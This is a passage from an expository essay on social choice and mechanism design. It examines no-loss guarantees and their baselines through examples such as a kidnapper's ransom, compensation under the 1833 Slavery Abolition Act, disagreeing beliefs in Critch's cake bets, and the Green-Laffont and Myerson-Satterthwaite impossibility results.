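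A reference lottery does not depend on possession or strength. Running random priority requires only each student's ranking of the rooms, although checking that nobody loses also requires the amounts. Random priority favours people with unusual tastes, such as student 3, who is certain to get a first choice because nobody else wants that room. Someone must also decide who takes part in the draw. An equal chance seems fair for the flat because Babaioff and Feige assume that the students share the rent equally and have equal claims to a room. It would seem less fair if student 1 had paid the whole rent. For rules without payments, another reference point is what would happen if a person abstained.

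A baseline based on rights requires a list of who is entitled to what. In the flat, the lease provides that list, and it favours student 1. The list is harder to write when there is no lease or the lease is unjust.

### The kidnapper's ransom

One participant in the 2013 discussion thought the guarantee was obviously unreasonable. Suppose someone gets much of their utility from having kidnapped and enslaved another person. Freeing the captive would make the kidnapper worse off, whereas keeping the captive enslaved would leave the captive no worse off than now. The original commenter replied that the wording might have distracted from the real problem, about bargaining and lotteries, and restated it in those terms. But the objection bears directly on the choice of baseline.

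Suppose captivity is worth £10,000 to the kidnapper and nothing to the captive, while release is worth £2,000 to the kidnapper and £100,000 to the captive. A rule that maximized the total would free the captive. With the present state as the baseline, the no-loss guarantee allows release only if someone pays the kidnapper a ransom of at least £8,000.

If the baseline is a forecast, the minimum ransom depends on how likely the police are to rescue the captive anyway. If that chance is 0.9, the kidnapper expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, and the minimum ransom falls to 0.8. If there are no police, it stays at 8. The kidnapper is owed nothing only if the baseline treats the captive as already free.

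Britain paid on this principle when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies. The preamble to the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* (reproduced in the Irish Statute Book) declared it "just and expedient" to free the enslaved and promised "a reasonable Compensation" to the people "hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves". The owners received £20 million, which was about 40 percent of the government's total spending in 1833, according to HM Treasury's letter *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2018). *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) reports that the government borrowed £15 million from a syndicate led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore and paid the rest in government stock. HM Treasury dates the final repayment to 2015 but attributes the delay to the type of bond rather than the size of the debt.

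The more than 800,000 people whom the Act emancipated received no compensation, and their unpaid labour provided part of the owners'. The Act turned everyone aged six or over into an "apprenticed" labourer, who had to keep working for the former owner without pay. Bennett and Dawkins (2023), in *Planning for the Bicentenary of the Abolition of Slavery and African Emancipation*, write that contemporaries valued the owners' total compensation at about £47 million, of which £27 million, more than half, was to come from this labour. Apprenticeship ended in 1838, four years after the Act took effect.

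The payment helped overcome resistance to abolishing slavery. Bennett and Dawkins blame much of the delay in abolition on the West India lobby, a parliamentary pressure group of planters, merchants and colonial agents, and describe compensation as part of the compromise that helped secure it. This fits the commenter's argument from prudence, which says that protection goes to those who can stop the project.

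But the owners' prospects were already getting worse. In August 1823 more than 10,000 enslaved people rose in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, and Bennett and Dawkins argue that the uprising strengthened the British anti-slavery movement. A forecast that allowed for more uprisings, or for abolition without payment, would have put the owners' baseline below the value of slavery continuing undisturbed. Even measured against the present state, the scheme left some taxpayers worse off, because they had to service the debt and valued abolition at less than their share of the cost.

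### Agreement that starts from an unjust position

Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, makes the complaint in general form. From the 1940s onwards, many economists stopped comparing one person's gains with another's and judged changes only by the Pareto criterion, which, Sen objects, "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues". He had written in 1970 that a society could be Pareto optimal and still be perfectly disgusting. If the only way to feed the hungry is to take something from people who live in luxury, the society is Pareto optimal, however many are starving.

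If the baseline is on the frontier, no Pareto improvement is available, so the guarantee keeps everyone's utility at its baseline level. Suppose Tom has already carried out the takeover from the earlier table, so that Rosa has 2, Sam has 5 and Tom has 20. Without payments, the guarantee rules out even a return to 10 each. With payments, they could adopt the lopsided reform and Rosa could give Tom 15, which would leave Rosa with 15, Sam with 12 and Tom with 20. Everyone would then be at or above the new baseline, but Tom would keep his full gain from the takeover.

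Pivato (2009) writes in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that economists who refuse to compare people's utilities can recommend only Pareto improvements on the status quo, and have to treat every other choice as "political". Measuring gains in money allows more comparisons, but Pivato points out that it favours the rich, who can bid more because each pound tends to matter less to them.

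The classic defence of starting from the status quo comes from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. In 1896 he proposed that parliaments vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and require unanimous or nearly unanimous approval. If a project is worth more than it costs, there is some way of dividing the cost that leaves every taxpayer better off. Wicksell's rule makes a majority look for that division when it could otherwise just make the minority pay. If nobody can find one, that is some evidence that the project isn't worth the money.

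The American economist James Buchanan built a theory of politics on this idea. He denied that anyone can measure society's welfare from an independent standpoint. In his view, the only good evidence that a change is an improvement is that the people affected agree to it, and they can only agree to changes from where they are now. Buchanan started from the status quo, without claiming it was just, because starting anywhere else requires the authority to impose that starting point on people who object, and he did not see where such authority could come from.

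Buchanan's argument is a good reason to take agreement seriously, but it gives much less reason to trust a refusal. If a captive and a kidnapper both accept a ransom, we learn that each prefers the deal to continued captivity. But a kidnapper's refusal to release the captive for nothing shows only that he would rather keep the captive. Buchanan himself accepted in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) that people emerging from anarchy might agree to something like a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they need to survive.

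Wicksell made an exception for such cases. He thought unanimity was a fair test of taxes only if the existing distribution of property was just. If people held privileges of doubtful legitimacy, he thought society could revise them without waiting for the holders to agree. That would cover the slave owners. But someone has to decide which holdings are doubtful, and they can't use Wicksell's unanimity rule to do it, since the holders would vote against calling their own holdings doubtful.

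A participant in the 2013 thread raised a related worry about AI. He expected that an AI acting on people's preferences would in practice leave nobody worse off, but he did not want to make this a constraint, because the AI's behaviour would then depend too much on the status quo. If Tom carries out his takeover the day before the AI starts, an AI with the constraint protects his 20. If he is a day late, it protects Rosa's 10 and Sam's 10, even though all three people want the same things in both cases.

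The builders would also have to decide whether to update the baseline. If they fix it at the starting date, it becomes harder to apply over time, and after a century nobody can say what a newly born person would have had without the AI. If they update it after every decision, the AI may never take back any gain, even one that came from a mistake. Removing the constraint would avoid both difficulties but leave Tom unprotected against the lopsided reform.

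### Whose rights?

A baseline of rights seems to avoid this problem, because it can protect people without protecting what they have stolen. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received voluntarily from someone who was entitled to it. If they got it in some other way, justice may require them to give it back. Under this baseline, the captive counts as already free, so the kidnapper loses nothing he was entitled to when he releases him. He may even owe the captive compensation. But calculating this baseline requires the history of everything people own and a theory of how to correct past wrongs, and Nozick admitted that he knew of no thorough treatment of the latter.

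The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive the baseline from a simpler test: one person has made another worse off if the second would have fared better in the first's absence. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he excluded from the starting point of a bargain any advantage that people had gained by making others worse off. A captive would be free without the kidnapper, so the kidnapper can't demand a ransom.

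Gauthier also argued that a bargain that starts from coercion may be unstable without continued coercion. He imagined masters who offer to stop using force if their slaves will serve them willingly. Both sides would gain, since force takes effort and resources from the masters and is painful to the slaves. But the slaves would accept only because of the force, and once it had gone they would have no reason to keep serving.

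Gauthier's test is easy to apply to a kidnapper but much harder with an employer, a parent or a neighbouring country, whose absence would change almost everything about a person's life. The test also favours people who would manage well alone. Someone who would die without help has death as a baseline, so almost any terms that keep them alive satisfy the guarantee. A critic who thinks people have a right to help in need would set the baseline higher, and the guarantee offers no way to settle that disagreement.

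An appeal to rights also leaves open whether legal or moral rights count. In 1833 the owners had a legal right to their slaves, as Parliament acknowledged when it described the owners as "entitled". They were owed compensation if the baseline is legal rights, but if it is a moral right to freedom, they were owed nothing and the enslaved had a claim for all the years they had been made to work.

The dispute is just as unsettled for A and B. If each has a right to half the universe, both have a baseline of 0, because half is no use to either, so every lottery is acceptable. If each has a right to an equal chance of getting its way, only a fair coin toss is acceptable. If the universe belongs to whoever claimed it first, and A did, the guarantee requires paperclips for certain. This baseline gives a clear answer in cases like kidnapping, where nearly everyone agrees about the rights, but elsewhere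 people have to argue about the rights instead of the baseline.

A baseline of rights also makes the guarantee less useful in practice. The kidnapper may have no right to his captive, but he still expects to lose from the captive's release, and he will resist if he can. If Parliament had denied that the slave owners had any claim, the West India lobby would have had even more reason to fight abolition. Those who adopt a baseline of rights therefore need enough power to overcome the people whose claims they reject, or they will have to pay those people anyway.

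## When people disagree about the probabilities

So far A and B have used the same forecast of their fight as the baseline, but they have no particular reason to agree about who would win. If each person measures losses with their own probabilities, the no-loss guarantee can fail by ruling out every compromise or by allowing a deal that is certain to leave someone worse off.

### Two optimists

Suppose A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning the fight, B has a 0.2 chance, and there is a 0.2 chance that neither wins. B thinks the same with the roles reversed. A accepts a lottery only if *p*, the probability of paperclips, is at least 0.6. B accepts only if the probability of staples, 1 − *p*, is at least 0.6, which means *p* can be at most 0.4, so no lottery satisfies both.

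More generally, if A puts its own chance of winning at *a* and B puts its own at *b*, the acceptable lotteries run from *p* = *a* to *p* = 1 − *b*, so there are none if *a* + *b* is more than 1. With the original chances of 0.3 each, the range was 0.4 wide. If each agent overrates its chance by 0.1, the range shrinks to 0.2. If each overrates it by 0.2, only the fair toss is left, and if they are any more optimistic, they fight.

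An AI with a better forecast does not solve this problem. It may calculate that each side has a 0.3 chance and offer a fair coin toss, which satisfies the guarantee by the AI's own figures. But A and B each expect their chance to fall from 0.6 to 0.5, so each has a reason to stop the AI. Their estimates can't both be right, because they add up to 1.2, but neither can tell from this who is wrong.

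### A bet that both expect to win

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example of the opposite failure. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

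With the even split as the baseline, this bet satisfies a guarantee judged by each person's own beliefs. Yet no single probability of red makes both better off in expectation. If that probability is *q*, Alice expects 30*q* and Bob expects 30(1 − *q*), so Alice gains only if *q* is above 2/3 and Bob only if it is below 1/3. At *q* = 1/2 each expects 15, which is less than the even split gives them. Whatever the colour, one of them gets nothing instead of half a cake.

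Mongin named this problem spurious unanimity in 1997. People disagree about both what they want and what will happen, and the two disagreements cancel out. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of citizens who all want their state to leave a union. Some want the state open to the wider world, others want it isolated, and each group expects independence to bring what it wants. Some of them will therefore get the opposite of what they want if the state leaves.

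Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, object that beliefs are treated too much like tastes if the bet is defended on the grounds that Alice and Bob know they disagree and should be free to back their own judgment. Two people who trade because they like different things aren't mistaken, since tastes can't be wrong, but if they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may well be mistaken. Someone can decline to arrange the bet without knowing which of them it is.

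### Harsanyi's theorem with different beliefs

In the theorem that led to the weighted sum, Harsanyi assumed that everyone knows the probabilities. Mongin proved in 1995 that the conclusion fails when people use their own probabilities. As Brandl summarizes the result in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), a group that maximizes expected utility and respects unanimity must have the same preferences as one of its members, unless all members have the same beliefs.

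A and B show why. Suppose A thinks there is a 0.9 chance that a comet will appear this year, and B thinks the chance is 0.1. Compare two options. Under the first, the universe becomes paperclips if the comet appears and stays useless to both agents if it doesn't. Under the second, a lottery with a known 0.9 chance decides between the same two results. A is indifferent between these options, and so is B, who gets 0 either way. Unanimity requires the group to be indifferent too, so if *q* is the group's own probability for the comet,

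*w*_A · *q* = *w*_A · 0.9.

Either *q* is 0.9 or A's weight is zero. The same comparison with staples and a known chance of 0.1 shows that either *q* is 0.1 or B's weight is zero. The group can assign only one probability to the comet, so it has to ignore one of the agents.

The argument works because each agent cares about a difference that doesn't matter to the other. It also weakens the guarantee, since a group that copies A's preferences will make paperclips and leave B with nothing.

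### Which agreements should count?

Most attempts to avoid Mongin's result narrow the unanimity premise, which economists call the Pareto principle. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) required the group to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone assigns the same probabilities to the events that determine what the options yield. They proved that the group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and the group's probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities.

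Their own example is a duel, and Dietrich gives numbers for a version of it. The first gentleman values winning at 1 and losing at −5. He thinks he has a 0.85 chance of winning, so he expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. The second also values winning at 1, but he values losing at 0 because he doesn't mind dying. He too thinks he has a 0.85 chance of winning, so he expects 0.85. Not duelling is worth 0 to both, so both want to fight. If the group gives the two men equal weight, it gives each an even chance of winning, and it values the first man's victory at 0.5 and the second's at −2. The duel is then worth −0.75 to the group, so it prefers to call it off.

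Averaging beliefs has a flaw, because people may agree about a probability only by accident. Suppose a coin is in one of three boxes. Rosa knows that it isn't in box 3 and Sam knows that it isn't in box 1, so each gives box 2 a probability of 1/2. A bet would cost each of them £10 if the coin is in box 2 and pay each of them £20 if it isn't. Each expects to gain £5, and since they agree about the relevant probability, the 2004 condition requires the group to accept. But together they know enough to work out that the coin is in box 2, so both will lose. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call this problem "complementary ignorance". They note that anyone who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition could also have pooled those people's information.

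Dietrich's solution is to average beliefs geometrically. With two people of equal weight, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Boxes 1 and 3 get probability 0 because each has been ruled out by one person, so box 2 gets probability 1.

Geometric averages also give the same result whether the group averages beliefs before or after learning something new. Suppose the two gentlemen learn that the second does not have the superior weapon he thought he probably had. With ordinary averages, the duel is worth about 0.08 if the group averages their beliefs and then updates, but −0.19 if the gentlemen update first. With geometric averages, it is worth 0.01 in either order. To get this result, Dietrich narrows the Pareto principle further, to cases in which people agree about the probability of every event.

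The 2014 no-betting condition counts a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it under their own beliefs and would also prefer it under some single shared belief, which nobody needs to actually hold. This excludes the cake bet but not Dietrich's version of the duel, because if the first gentleman had a 0.9 chance of winning, he would expect to gain 0.4 and the second would expect to gain 0.1. The duel would fail a stricter test that required everyone to gain under each person's actual beliefs, because under the second gentleman's beliefs, the first has an expected loss of 4.1.

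Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only where people's probabilities converge. Suppose two people are guessing a number between 0 and 1. One thinks high numbers more likely, with probability density 2*x*, and the other thinks low numbers more likely, with density 2(1 − *x*). The first person gives the first decimal digit a 0.01 chance of being zero, and the second gives it a 0.19 chance. For the second digit their probabilities are 0.091 and 0.109, and for the third they are 0.0991 and 0.1009. Both approach one in ten for later digits. Pivato and Tchouante call this almost-objective uncertainty. Their axiom requires the group to follow unanimous preferences in the limit, as the options depend on later and later digits. It implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it doesn't restrict the group's beliefs. They think those beliefs should be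 settled separately, because what the group should believe is a question about evidence, while how to weigh people's interests is a question of ethics.

The next table applies these conditions to the cake, the duel, and a fight with disputed odds. In the fight, A thinks each side has a 0.3 chance of winning, while B thinks A has a 0.2 chance and B has a 0.4 chance. Both would prefer a fair coin toss.

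| Condition | When unanimity binds the group | Cake bet | Duel | Toss instead of fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pareto principle | always | yes | yes | yes |
| Shared probabilities (2004) | people agree about the events that matter | no | no | no |
| Dietrich's condition | people agree about all events | no | no | no |
| No-betting (2014) | some single belief makes everyone gain | no | yes | yes |
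| Almost-objective uncertainty | in the limit, as disagreement disappears | no | no | no |

None of these conditions protects a lone objector, because each applies only when preferences are unanimous. If the group maximizes a weighted sum using averaged beliefs, B's expected utility can still fall, whether calculated with B's probabilities, A's or the group's. The conditions protect individuals only if the group must stay at the baseline unless a condition endorses the alternative. Anyone who expects to lose can then block a change, even if their forecast is absurd. The no-betting condition suits this purpose best, since it rejects the cake bet but allows A and B to replace a fight with a toss even though they disagree about the odds. Under the other narrowed conditions, they would have to keep fighting.

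The no-betting condition doesn't help with the two optimists, though, because each sincerely expects to lose from any toss. Overruling them would require basing the guarantee on a common forecast. Averaging their beliefs gives each a 0.4 chance of winning, which allows any lottery from *p* = 0.4 to *p* = 0.6. Neither agent could then claim a loss under the rules, but both would still prefer to fight.

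### People who won't name a single probability

So far everyone has had an exact probability in mind, but A might say only that its chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.6. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, such a person considers a whole set of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well under all of them. If one option does better under some of the probabilities and worse under others, the person doesn't rank them.

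The guarantee then has two readings. On the strict reading, A must not lose under any probability it considers possible, so it needs *p* to be at least 0.6, and if B is equally unsure, no lottery is acceptable. On the lenient reading, one favourable probability is enough, so every lottery from *p* = 0.3 to *p* = 0.7 is acceptable. The strict reading lets people claim a loss just because they can't rule one out, which would block almost everything in a complicated world.

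The lenient reading also has a problem, as an example in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows. Two politicians are considering a reform. In one state of the world it gives the first politician 30 and the second −70, and in the other state these figures are reversed. The status quo gives both 0. Both think the probability of the first state is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 the first politician expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, and at 0.2 the second expects the same. Neither can therefore conclude that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, so the lenient guarantee allows the reform, even though it leaves them 40 worse off in total in either state. This is spurious unanimity again, but here the two have the same beliefs and rely on different probabilities within the same range.

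Kurata and Nakamura study a principle for groups whose members may reserve judgment: if nobody finds *X* at least as good as *Y*, the group must not either. They prove that a group bound by this principle can take account of several people's tastes only if those people all have the same single probability. Otherwise it must follow one person's tastes and ignore everyone else's. Their remedy is to apply the principle only when people agree about which results are better. The group's own set of probabilities must then include some weighted average of each combination of its members' probabilities. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) prove a similar result for people who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. The remedy for uncertain beliefs doesn't apply to A and B's fight, since they disagree about which result is better.

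Allowing vague beliefs doesn't help the ordinary Pareto principle much either. If people's sets of probabilities all share at least one member, the group can give weight to everyone. But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that if people find some probabilities more plausible than others, the group has to ignore someone unless there is a probability that everyone finds most plausible. If A's best guess about the comet is 0.50 and B's is 0.51, the group has to give one of them no weight, however much their ranges overlap.

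Gilboa and Samuelson suggest in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting condition may be too strict for people who don't reason with exact probabilities, because it requires a common probability.

### More weight for better predictions

Unlike the work discussed so far, which treats the cake bet as something to avoid, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) presents such bets as a way to make cooperation more attractive. Critch worries that two nations may race to build competing AI systems if a shared one doesn't offer each of them enough, so he looks for policies that are Pareto optimal by the parties' own beliefs.

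An agent with fixed weights can't carry out the cake bet. Once it sees the cake, it knows the colour, but the colour doesn't affect how much either person enjoys eating it. If neither weight is more than twice the other, the agent splits the cake and each person gets 20. Otherwise, the same person gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Critch and Russell also check the ties and find that no fixed weights give both people 27.

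Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal agent must instead maximize

*w*₁ · *P*₁(*o*) · EU₁ + *w*₂ · *P*₂(*o*) · EU₂,

where *o* is everything the agent has observed, *P*₁(*o*) is the probability that the first person originally gave to those observations (taking the agent's own actions as given), and EU₁ is what that person now expects by their own beliefs. Whoever predicted the observations better gains weight.

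To see why, imagine that a weighted coin has put the agent in one of two worlds: one where Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility counts, or one where Bob's beliefs are correct and only his utility counts. Maximizing expected utility then means maximizing a weighted sum of what Alice and Bob each expect, which is what Pareto optimality requires. Each observation is evidence about which world the agent is in, so the weights change just as probabilities do under Bayes' rule.

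Now suppose there are two cakes, one today and one tomorrow. Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Each applies their earlier beliefs to both cakes, and neither thinks today's colour is evidence about tomorrow's.

| Colours seen | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | What happens to the latest cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | n/a |
| red | 0.90 | 0.10 | Alice gets it all |
| red, red | 0.99 | 0.01 | Alice gets it all |
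| red, green | 0.50 | 0.50 | they split it |

If the first cake is green, the same happens with Alice and Bob swapped. Based on their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each expect 54.9 from the two cakes, compared with 40 if they split both.

This doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, because the agent has no single belief about the colour. It calculates Alice's expected utility with Alice's probabilities and Bob's with Bob's, so it treats the colour as important even though neither of them cares about it.

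Bets can even help the two optimists. Suppose an AI simulates their fight, repeats the simulation until one side wins, and gives that side the universe. A thinks it is three times as likely to win as B, so it expects 0.75 from the simulation and 0.6 from a real fight. B expects the same. The simulation also passes the no-betting test, because if each side had a 0.4 chance in the fight, the simulation would give each 0.5. But both would have to trust the simulation, and the loser would have to accept the result.

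Critch points out several gaps in his result. Pareto optimality doesn't ensure that nobody loses, so the no-loss guarantee depends on how the starting weights are chosen and, when there are ties, on which of the equally good policies is chosen. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob is confident because he has seen the baker's order, Alice should learn from him instead of betting against him, and Critch suggests she might give up some weight in exchange for the information. People may also exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, or misreport their beliefs, to get better terms.

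### Has Bob been made worse off?

If the first cake is red, Bob's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Whether that makes him worse off depends on when he does the calculation.

| When Bob calculates | Two cakes under the agreement | Two cakes split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| before the first cake | 54.9 | 40 |
| after a red cake | 18 | 40 |
| after two red cakes | 0 | 40 |

Before the first cake, the guarantee holds by a wide margin. Bob accepted the risk that his preferences would get less weight in return for the chance that they would get more, so he can't complain that the agreement was unfair by his own beliefs. But once the first cake turns out to be red, he would like to leave. He has a 0.9 chance of half a cake tomorrow, which gives him an expected utility of 18, whereas splitting tomorrow's cake for certain would give him 20. Critch and Russell acknowledge this problem, writing that such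 contracts could help negotiations if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets have been settled.

An addendum to *A fungibility theorem* discusses the same difficulty. A policy that looks like a Pareto improvement by today's beliefs may not have looked like one yesterday, and the addendum leaves open which beliefs should count. An outsider might reject both sets of beliefs. If each cake is in fact equally likely to be red or green, the agreement gives Alice and Bob 32.5 each in expectation, so both were worse off from the moment they signed it.

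One remedy is to renew the guarantee every morning by resetting the weights to 0.5. Each cake then becomes a separate bet worth 27 to each person, so nobody wants to leave before the day's cake arrives. Over two days each expects 54 instead of 54.9, a small loss. The reset also stops early mistakes from accumulating. Without it, three red cakes in a row would make Alice's weight 729 times Bob's, and Bob would then need three green ones in a row to get even half a cake. But the reset protects Bob only until he sees the day's colour. If the guarantee also applied after that, it would rule out the bet, because whoever had lost would always rather have half the cake.

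## Getting honest reports when payments are possible

Critch's worry that people may misreport their beliefs to get better terms applies equally to their preferences. In the earlier example, Rosa made the lopsided reform acceptable to Tom by paying him. The same repair works for any decision with a positive surplus, provided that people can pay one another and that everyone's gains and losses are known. Let *vᵢ* be person *i*'s gain from the decision in money (negative for a loss), *S* the surplus and *n* the number of people. If each person receives a transfer of

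*S*/*n* − *vᵢ*,

the transfers sum to zero and everyone ends up *S*/*n* above the baseline. Voters sometimes arrange such payments among themselves, if they trust one another to pay.

Often, though, only person *i* knows *vᵢ*. Suppose Rosa wants to dig a drain across Sam's land. The drain is worth 10 to her and −4 to him, in thousands of pounds, and the baseline is no drain. The surplus is 6, so under the formula Rosa pays Sam 7 and each gains 3. But if Sam claims that he would lose 8, he receives 9 and gains 5. If instead Rosa claims that the drain is worth only 6 to her, she pays 5 and gains 5. If they both lie, their reports add up to −2, the drain doesn't go ahead, and they miss a gain of 6.

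### Everyone claims the whole surplus

A rule is strategy-proof if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In 1977 the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no strategy-proof rule can always choose the decision with the largest total value while also satisfying the no-loss guarantee and needing no outside money.

To see why, suppose Rosa has reported 10. Sam's report can affect his transfer only by changing whether the drain goes ahead. If two reports led to the same decision but different transfers, he would give whichever paid more, whether or not it was true. So he faces only two possible transfers, one if the drain goes ahead and one if it doesn't.

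Efficiency requires the drain whenever Sam's loss is below 10. Sam will want the same thing only if he receives exactly 10 more with the drain than without it. If the difference were 8 and his loss were 9, he would claim a loss of 11 to stop the drain. If the difference were 12 and his loss were 11, he would claim a loss of 9 to get the money.

Sam's real loss is 4, so the drain leaves him 10 − 4 = 6 better off than he would be without it, which is the whole surplus. The same argument applies to everyone, so each person's gain over the baseline is

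*S* − *hᵢ*,

where *hᵢ* is a charge that may depend on other people's reports but not on person *i*'s own.

The guarantee requires that no one end up worse off. If Sam's loss were 10 or more, there would be no surplus and he would end up with −*h*, so his charge *h* can't be positive. Since the charge doesn't depend on his report, it can't be positive when his loss is 4 either. Sam must therefore gain at least 6, and by the same reasoning so must Rosa. Their gains must total at least 12, but the surplus is only 6. Rosa can pay at most 4 and Sam must receive at least 10, so an outsider has to supply at least 6. With *n* people, the gains must total at least *n* times the surplus *S*, which leaves a deficit of at least (*n* − 1)*S*.

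Giving up any one of the requirements makes the others achievable:

| Rule | Rosa | Sam | Outsider | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charges | +6 | +6 | −6 | someone has to pay the subsidy |
| Charge each person what the other could have had alone | +6 | −4 | +4 | Sam loses |
| Fixed price of 5, if both agree | +5 | +1 | 0 | some worthwhile drains don't go ahead |

Under the second rule, Rosa could have had 10 if Sam's interests had not counted, so Sam's charge is 10 and he ends up with 6 − 10 = −4. Rosa's charge is 0, because Sam would have gained nothing without her. She still pays 4 for the harm to Sam, but the money has to leave the group, because if Sam received it, he could increase it by exaggerating his loss.

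Both people have reason to report honestly because neither can change the fixed price. But if Sam's loss were 7, he would turn down a payment of 5, even though Rosa would gain 10. A more complex rule would not avoid this problem. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1987 proof by Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson about trade between one buyer and one seller. They showed that fixed prices, including prices drawn at random, are the only strategy-proof rules that satisfy the guarantee and balance the budget. The result applies to Rosa and Sam because he is in effect selling her permission to dig.

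The impossibility also depends on how much people know in advance. If everyone knew that Sam could never lose more than 5 and that Rosa could never gain less than 8, the drain would always be worth digging, and any price between 5 and 8 would leave neither worse off.

### How much an outsider would need to know

Yuta Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, works out how much someone must know about the surplus to escape the Green-Laffont result. Suppose a mediator has land records and crop yields, and uses them to announce a number *r* before anyone reports. The drain then goes ahead only if the reported gains and losses add up to at least (*n* − 1)*r*/*n*. If it does, each person gains

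*S* − (*n* − 1)*r*/*n*,

and otherwise everyone stays at the baseline. Honesty is the best policy because each person's payoff is the total gain minus a fixed amount, so each wants the drain exactly when the total is large enough.

For Rosa and Sam, the fixed amount is *r*/2. If the mediator announces 8, Rosa pays 8, Sam receives 6, and the remaining 2 leaves the group. Rosa and Sam each gain 2. If the mediator announces 6, Rosa pays 7, Sam receives 7, and each gains 3.

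| *r* | Smallest total accepted | Does the drain go ahead? | Each person's gain | Money leaving the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | yes | 4 | −2 (a subsidy) |
| 6 | 3 | yes | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | yes | 0 | 6 |
| 14 | 7 | no | 0 | 0 |

With two people, the rule is efficient and needs no subsidy if the surplus is either zero or between *r*/2 and *r*. The mediator can therefore announce any *r* from 6 to 12. A number outside that range creates a deficit or stops a worthwhile drain, but it never leaves Rosa or Sam below the baseline. A mediator who wants to avoid a deficit has a reason to guess high, but a higher guess leaves less for the two of them.

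The mediator must know the surplus more precisely in larger groups. It has to lie between (*n* − 1)*r*/*n* and *r*, which is the top tenth of the interval from 0 to *r* for ten people and the top hundredth for a hundred. Nakamura proves that the range the surplus must lie in can't be widened. Nobody is allowed to lose at the bottom of this range, and each extra pound of surplus raises everyone's gain by a pound, so each person gains at least *r*/*n* at the top. Together these gains use up the entire surplus, so a wider range would make people lose at the bottom or require a subsidy at the top.

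The budget balances exactly only if *r* equals the surplus. The proof of this assumes at least three options, including the baseline. The mediator can't get this number from the participants, because setting *r* to the surplus they reported would turn the rule into the equal split from before, and Sam would again gain by claiming to lose 8. The method therefore suits a boundary dispute, where outside evidence may give a rough value for the land. It is hard to imagine anyone knowing the surplus for a million people to within one part in a million without already knowing what those people want.

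*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) proposes a way to return money that a rule leaves over. An ordinary refund would give people a reason to misreport, because their reports affect its size. Instead, the designer publishes two or more payment formulas in advance and selects one after the reports, by a procedure that nobody can influence. When *r* is 8, one formula could give the leftover 2 to Rosa and another could give it to Sam. If each judges the arrangement by the formula that is worst for them, neither counts on the refund, so both report honestly. One of them then ends up with 4 and the other with 2.

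This works only for people who are that pessimistic. If they know the odds of each formula, they count the expected refund, and the method can repair only rules that were already balanced. It also doesn't reduce the Green-Laffont deficit, since there is no leftover money to return.

### A buyer and a seller who expect honesty

Strategy-proofness is demanding because reporting honestly must be each person's best choice whatever the others do. Economists often use a weaker condition, Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which honesty is best for someone who knows the probabilities of the others' types and expects them to be honest.

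In 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described rules that meet this condition, always choose the efficient decision and balance the budget. Each person receives a payment equal to the average effect of their report on everyone else, and the others fund it. Because that average is taken over all the reports the others might make, they can't reduce what they pay by changing their own reports.

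Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that adding the no-loss guarantee generally makes this impossible too. In their model, a seller owns an object, and the seller and buyer each privately know what it is worth to them. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in its own range, with the ranges overlapping. Without a subsidy, no rule can both satisfy the guarantee at the interim stage and transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more.

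The proof covers haggling as well as formal rules. For any way of bargaining, one can imagine a broker who asks both sides for their values, works out how they would have bargained, and carries out the result. If one side could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by bargaining differently.

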